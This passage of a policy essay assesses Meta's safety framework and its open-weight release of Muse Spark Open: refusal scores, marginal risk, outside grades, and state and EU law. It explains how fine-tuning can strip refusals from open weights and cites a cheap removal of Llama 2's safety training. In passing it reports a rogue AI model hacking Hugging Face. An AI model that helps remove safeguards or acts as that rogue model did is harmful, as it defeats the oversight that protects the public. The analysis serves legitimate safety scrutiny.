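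The missing report matters because Meta had committed to one. Version 2 of the framework calls for an updated report when Meta moves a model from closed to open release. In April, Meta also promised additional reports if it deployed Muse Spark in substantially different contexts or released versions with distinct risks. Meta kept that promise when it added a mode in which several agents reason together. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers that mode separately, even though Meta found the same risk levels as before. Opening the weights is a much larger change, but Meta released them before publishing an updated report.

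Muse Spark's first report also came out after its launch, but Meta could still have withdrawn that model if a reader had found a serious error, which it cannot do with Muse Spark Open.

The underlying danger probably did not fall between April and October, since Muse Spark 1.1 already looked riskier before mitigation than the original, and 1.2 is its successor. Other changes could explain the release. The new safety training may resist retraining well enough to bring a high-risk model down to moderate, which would be an important technical result, and researchers would want to see the evidence. Meta might also have assumed attackers with little money or skill, or the renamed framework might set different thresholds from version 2. Harder tests might also have shown that 1.2 was not high-risk. The October announcement is consistent with all of these explanations, but some are much more reassuring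 than others.

### What refusal scores leave out

Meta's refusal scores for the original Muse Spark were excellent. On BioTIER, the model scored 98.0%, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.4% for GPT-5.4. But a high refusal score is weak evidence that a model is safe to publish, for two reasons.

Meta ran the refusal tests on the deployed system, which includes protections outside the model, so the refusal rate of the weights alone could be lower.

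The larger problem is that a refusal score measures what a model is willing to answer, while the danger of open weights depends on what it is able to answer. Suppose a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests and would give useful help with half of the rest. A user of the app gets useful help about once in a hundred requests. Now suppose someone fine-tunes the model until it stops refusing, and its knowledge stays intact. That person gets useful help with about half of all requests, fifty times as often, from a model that scored 98% when its developer tested it. (Careless fine-tuning can damage a model's abilities, so the real figure might be lower.)

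Safety post-training may not solve this, because it comes after the model has learned biology and chemistry and mostly teaches it when to withhold that information. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data should be harder to undo, because an attacker would then have to train the model on the subject.

Fine-tuning a model of this size takes expensive hardware and some skill, but one attacker can do it and pass the altered copy to others. Meta and PyTorch supply tools for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on Muse Spark Open. The tools are meant for developers with legitimate reasons to adapt the model, but they would also work for removing refusals.

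More useful evidence would come from what Meta calls the "helpful-only" model, which has had no alignment training. Meta used a helpful-only model of the original Muse Spark to estimate an upper bound on its abilities. For an open release, such a model is a fair starting point for estimating what an attacker could have. A convincing report on Muse Spark Open would add the results of the further training in dangerous fields that version 2 requires, and show how much effort it takes to undo the new safety training.

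### Chinese models and the marginal-risk argument

Meta calls Muse Spark Open "the most capable US open-weight model to date". That claim doesn't cover Chinese open models, which anyone can already download. If the best of those are about as capable, releasing Muse Spark Open adds little risk.

Meta's April report has some evidence on this, which is better than a general benchmark because it covers dangerous tasks. Meta tested the original Muse Spark and three unnamed open models on the practical bottlenecks in carrying out a chemical or biological attack. The strongest open model scored 56.3 on biological threats, ahead of Muse Spark's 50.0. The two tied at 92.0 on operational execution, and Muse Spark led on chemical threats by 66.7 to 53.3. On a test of social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access), Muse Spark scored 57.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored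 54.0.

So even in April, someone planning an attack could have downloaded a model roughly as helpful as Muse Spark on most of these measures. This is the best argument for the October release, and critics of open weights tend to give it too little weight.

But the figures only partly support the argument that equivalent open models already existed. Muse Spark led by 13 points on chemical threats, and Meta published a later version than the one it tested. In April, the argument depended on a single model, because the other two open models were far behind (both scored zero on chemical threats). Meta also stopped exempting models that a rival could match in April, so it would be odd to defend an October release mainly by pointing to equivalents.

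TechCentral.ie reports that Wang expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and wants the centre of open-source AI to be in the United States. That goal is a reason to publish a model that competes with Chinese models. It also conflicts with caution, because a model that added nothing to what they offer would attract few users.

Meta is keeping its best models closed, including Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full, which it launched shortly before the October release. Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier* reports that Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of general ability, two points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Wang cited security and performance as the reasons for generally keeping such models closed.

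This makes some sense, because Meta ran Muse Spark 1.2 on its own servers for about ten weeks before publishing the weights, which gave it time to see how people misused the model. But "not our most advanced" is a relative limit, and a no-go line is supposed to be absolute. Each time Meta builds a better closed model, Wang's rule alone would allow it to release the previous one, whatever the older model can do, so Muse Wonder could be next.

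## How outsiders judge the commitments

Outsiders can judge Meta's commitments by whether they are specific enough to tell when Meta breaks them, and whether there is reason to expect Meta to keep them. Clearer wording would make violations easier to recognize, but it might not give outsiders any more reason to expect Meta to comply.

### Could an outsider recognise a breach?

The Center for AI Policy, an American group that wanted binding safety evaluations, reviewed the first framework in the week Meta published it. The group called Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release a "refreshing concession", but objected that the framework covered only deliberate misuse and ignored what AI agents might do on their own. It found "uniquely enable" unclear, asking whether a model would still "uniquely" enable a bioweapon attack if a small group of human experts could design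 the weapon without it. It also complained that a model crossed a threshold only if it had all the enabling capabilities for a threat, so help with one important step would not count.

That last complaint applies more to the critical level than to the high level, which required only significant uplift. Version 2 addresses much of the remaining criticism, since it covers loss of control and requires Meta to assess whether a model is a material factor in a threat scenario.

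The 2025 framework had other gaps. It set a very high threshold for cyber outcomes, and it listed mitigations without a standard for how well each had to work. A critical rating, which required Meta to stop development, applied only if Meta could not mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment. Meta could therefore have avoided stopping by proposing a narrower deployment, or by pointing to restrictions so heavy that few people would want the product.

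Version 2 is easier to check, but mostly on procedure. On October 15, outsiders could see that Muse Spark Open had come out without an updated preparedness report, but they couldn't tell from Meta's announcement whether the model was a material factor in a threat scenario. Even the 75% screening figure for cyber risk only helps outsiders if Meta publishes the score.

### How Meta compares with other companies

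The newest broad assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale technological risk. Seven outside experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas. The institute let the reviewers decide how much weight to give each indicator.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, graded twelve companies' frameworks on their text alone. They adapted their 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored whether a commitment was present, not whether it was good, and gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will".

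*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI capabilities, covers twelve companies. It describes what their policies have in common and does not score or rank them.

| Assessor | What it covers | Meta framework assessed | Meta's result | Meta's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Overall safety practice | Versions of July 2025 and April 2026 | D+ (1.32 out of 4.3) | 4th of 9 |
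| Future of Life Institute | Safety frameworks only | Versions of July 2025 and April 2026 | C− | 4th of 9 |
| Stelling and colleagues | Framework text only | 2025 framework | 21% | 4th of 12 |
| METR | Framework text only | 2025 framework | No score | No rank |

Meta came fourth of the nine companies in the institute's index, but four of the nine had published no framework, so it was fourth of the five that had. In the SaferAI study, Meta finished behind Anthropic (34%), OpenAI (33%) and G42 (24%), an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI had helped to write. Stelling and colleagues disclose that connection. They also report that AI Lab Watch, an independent tracker that considers research and other practices as well as frameworks, gave Meta 5%.

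Meta's grades have improved since the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which it came sixth of eight, with a D overall and a D+ for its framework. The 2026 revision probably explains part of the gain. The evidence for the newer index ends on June 3, 2026, so the grade does not cover the release of Muse Spark Open. SaferAI's 21% rating may be out of date, because the Future of Life Institute says SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

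Mistral, a French company that publishes its model weights, came last in the index and told AFP that the index does not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection has some merit, because one indicator rewards companies for preventing fine-tuning from disabling a model's safeguards, which is much harder when anyone can download the model. But that difficulty also makes open models riskier, so an index that ignored it would be less useful. Nor does the objection explain why Mistral has published no framework.

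### Is the science too immature for firm thresholds?

The institute's reviewers praised Meta's "strong threat modeling", and Stelling and colleagues gave Meta the highest score of any company for risk modelling, 41%. Meta had published concrete scenarios, which most companies had not. The reviewers were less impressed by the thresholds. They judged Meta's treatment of chemical and biological risk inadequate, and the institute found no published capability threshold or benchmark for that domain. (The refusal figures in version 2 concern safeguards, so they do not fill this gap.)

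Meta in effect replies that nobody yet knows how to set good numerical thresholds. The SaferAI results support this. On risk analysis and evaluation, the part of the study that covers thresholds, the best company scored 28% and Meta 27%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 28%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

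In governance, however, a company that copied its peers' best practices would have scored 75%. Meta scored 15%, below the median of 20%. Naming a risk officer or hiring an auditor requires no advance in evaluation science. Version 2 has since named the responsible executives and promised protection for employees who report violations, which would probably raise the score. But the Future of Life Institute found no internal or external audit function in it.

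Another defence of Meta is that fixed numbers quickly become outdated, which is true. Numbers can also be nearly useless. xAI's framework has quantitative thresholds, but the institute gave it a D because no procedure connects them to deployment decisions. A number helps if reaching it triggers a stated action and the company explains any later change to it. Meta's cyber figures partly meet the first condition. For the second, Meta published a change log with version 2, so outsiders can at least compare the old wording with the new.

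### Is there reason to expect Meta to keep them?

Meta reviews its framework at least once a year and updates it "as appropriate". It needs some power to revise the framework in response to new evidence, but it can use the same power to loosen a limit shortly before that limit would apply.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally as models approached dangerous levels. One reviewer objected that developers need not apply their rules strictly when competitors don't. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

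The charge is only partly fair in Meta's case. Version 2 softened the action Meta would take at the critical level, but it also made rivals' models less relevant to Meta's thresholds.

Some developers have procedures that make it harder to weaken their commitments unnoticed. OpenAI promises to say so publicly if it relaxes its safeguards because of what other developers have released. Anthropic requires approval from its board and a separate trust when a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to proceed. The institute lists no such procedure for Meta.

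Verification is even weaker. Anthropic commits to a third-party review about once a year, limited to whether it followed its own procedures. OpenAI's board has a safety committee that can reverse management's decisions. Meta has let outside testers such as Apollo Research examine its models, which is useful but doesn't check whether executives followed the framework. Meta's board oversees compliance, but version 2 of the framework does not specify the board's power over deployment. Zuckerberg's plan to have independent directors approve release criteria could improve this if the directors also see the evidence for each release.

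Without an audit, outsiders depend heavily on employees to report violations. Version 2 lets employees do so confidentially or anonymously and protects them from retaliation. The institute's reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other cases of suppressing dissent. An employee deciding whether to speak up would probably pay more attention to those cases than to the policy.

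Open release makes it easier for outsiders to test how retraining changes what Muse Spark Open will do, since anyone with enough hardware can run the test. But if Meta misjudged the model, outsiders would find out only after the release.

#### Licence terms as a safeguard

Once Meta had released a model's weights, its only remaining restriction would be the licence. In 2024 Transformer argued that such terms cannot restrain anyone who has the weights. It was responding to a Reuters report that the Chinese military had used Llama to develop AI tools. Meta replied that any such use was unauthorised and against its policy, which was true, but the policy had not prevented the use. Transformer also cited a study in which researchers removed Llama 2's safety training for $200, and noted that people could download copies with the safeguards already removed.

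The article concedes that users can get around closed models' safeguards too. Most of its examples are ordinary cybercrime, far less severe than the catastrophic outcomes Meta's limits are meant to prevent. The examples show that Meta has to apply its no-go line before release and should not count the licence as a mitigation, but they do not show that Meta has crossed the line.

What Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open lacked was evidence of how the model performs after hostile retraining.

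#### OpenAI's comparison case

OpenAI supplied evidence of this kind in August 2025, when it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Before the release, it fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, imitating a well-resourced attacker. It published its methods and results, reporting that even the altered model did not reach OpenAI's "high" threshold in either field.

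OpenAI was still judging its own model against its own threshold, and a determined attacker might later do better than its testers. But critics had a specific claim to dispute and a method they could try to repeat. Meta could give its critics the same without publishing the most dangerous details of its tests.

#### Competitive pressure

Defenders of open weights argue that if Meta sets strict limits, less cautious developers will come to dominate. The premise has good support. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had published no safety framework when the institute assessed them, and Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). The same report includes an example of the drawbacks of caution. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, said that after a rogue OpenAI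 model hacked it, it used a Chinese open model in its defence because closed models restrict cybersecurity work.

Like marginal risk, the argument depends on what is already public. If no equally dangerous open model exists, Meta would itself be the less cautious developer cited as the danger. Without the distinction between models that are already public and models that might be, the argument would justify releasing a model at any level of danger, because a competitor might always release one later.

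Meta's promises are also less credible because a company that believes restraint will let its rivals shape the future has a strong reason to decide, in a borderline case, that its model does not cross the line.

### What the law adds

In February 2025, the Center for AI Policy wrote that nothing in the United States required Meta to keep its own safety promises. California has since passed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic capabilities. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

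Meta seems to expect the California law to apply to it. The whistleblowing passage in version 2 uses the statute's phrase, a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. So Meta's published framework is binding in California, within limits. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, but that what counts as a violation is still unclear. The fine is small for a company of Meta's size, and a public finding that Meta had broken its own safety rules would hurt it more.

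Meta also still writes the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow. The law lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification, so the public can see when a company weakens its commitments, but the law doesn't prevent it from doing so. The law also gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague, because a promise to withhold models that score above a stated figure is easier to break, and easier to prove broken, than a promise about "material" contributions.

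Illinois's SB 315 goes further on verification by requiring large developers to hire a third party each year for an independent audit of their compliance. The Future of Life Institute lists it among state laws in force or due to take effect. The audits would address the largest gap the graders found in Meta's governance.

Publishing its weights does not free Meta from the main duties of the EU's AI Act. The Act exempts open-source models from some requirements, but Constantin reports that the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, the category that covers the most capable ones. Muse Spark Open's commercial restrictions might disqualify it anyway. The EU also has a code of practice that asks companies for "clear and measurable thresholds". According to the Center for AI Safety's *EU Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code is voluntary, but companies must still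 comply with the Act and may use other methods if they can show these are at least as safe. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code, so it has to show that its own methods meet that standard.

The US federal government appears to be leaving open models alone. The Trump administration told developers in August 2026 that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to two unnamed sources in a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. If the report is right, the tests leave out models that nobody can recall after release. A month earlier, the government had taken a closer interest in a closed model, GPT-5.6. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited the model to trusted partners at the government's request, so that its capabilities could be assessed.
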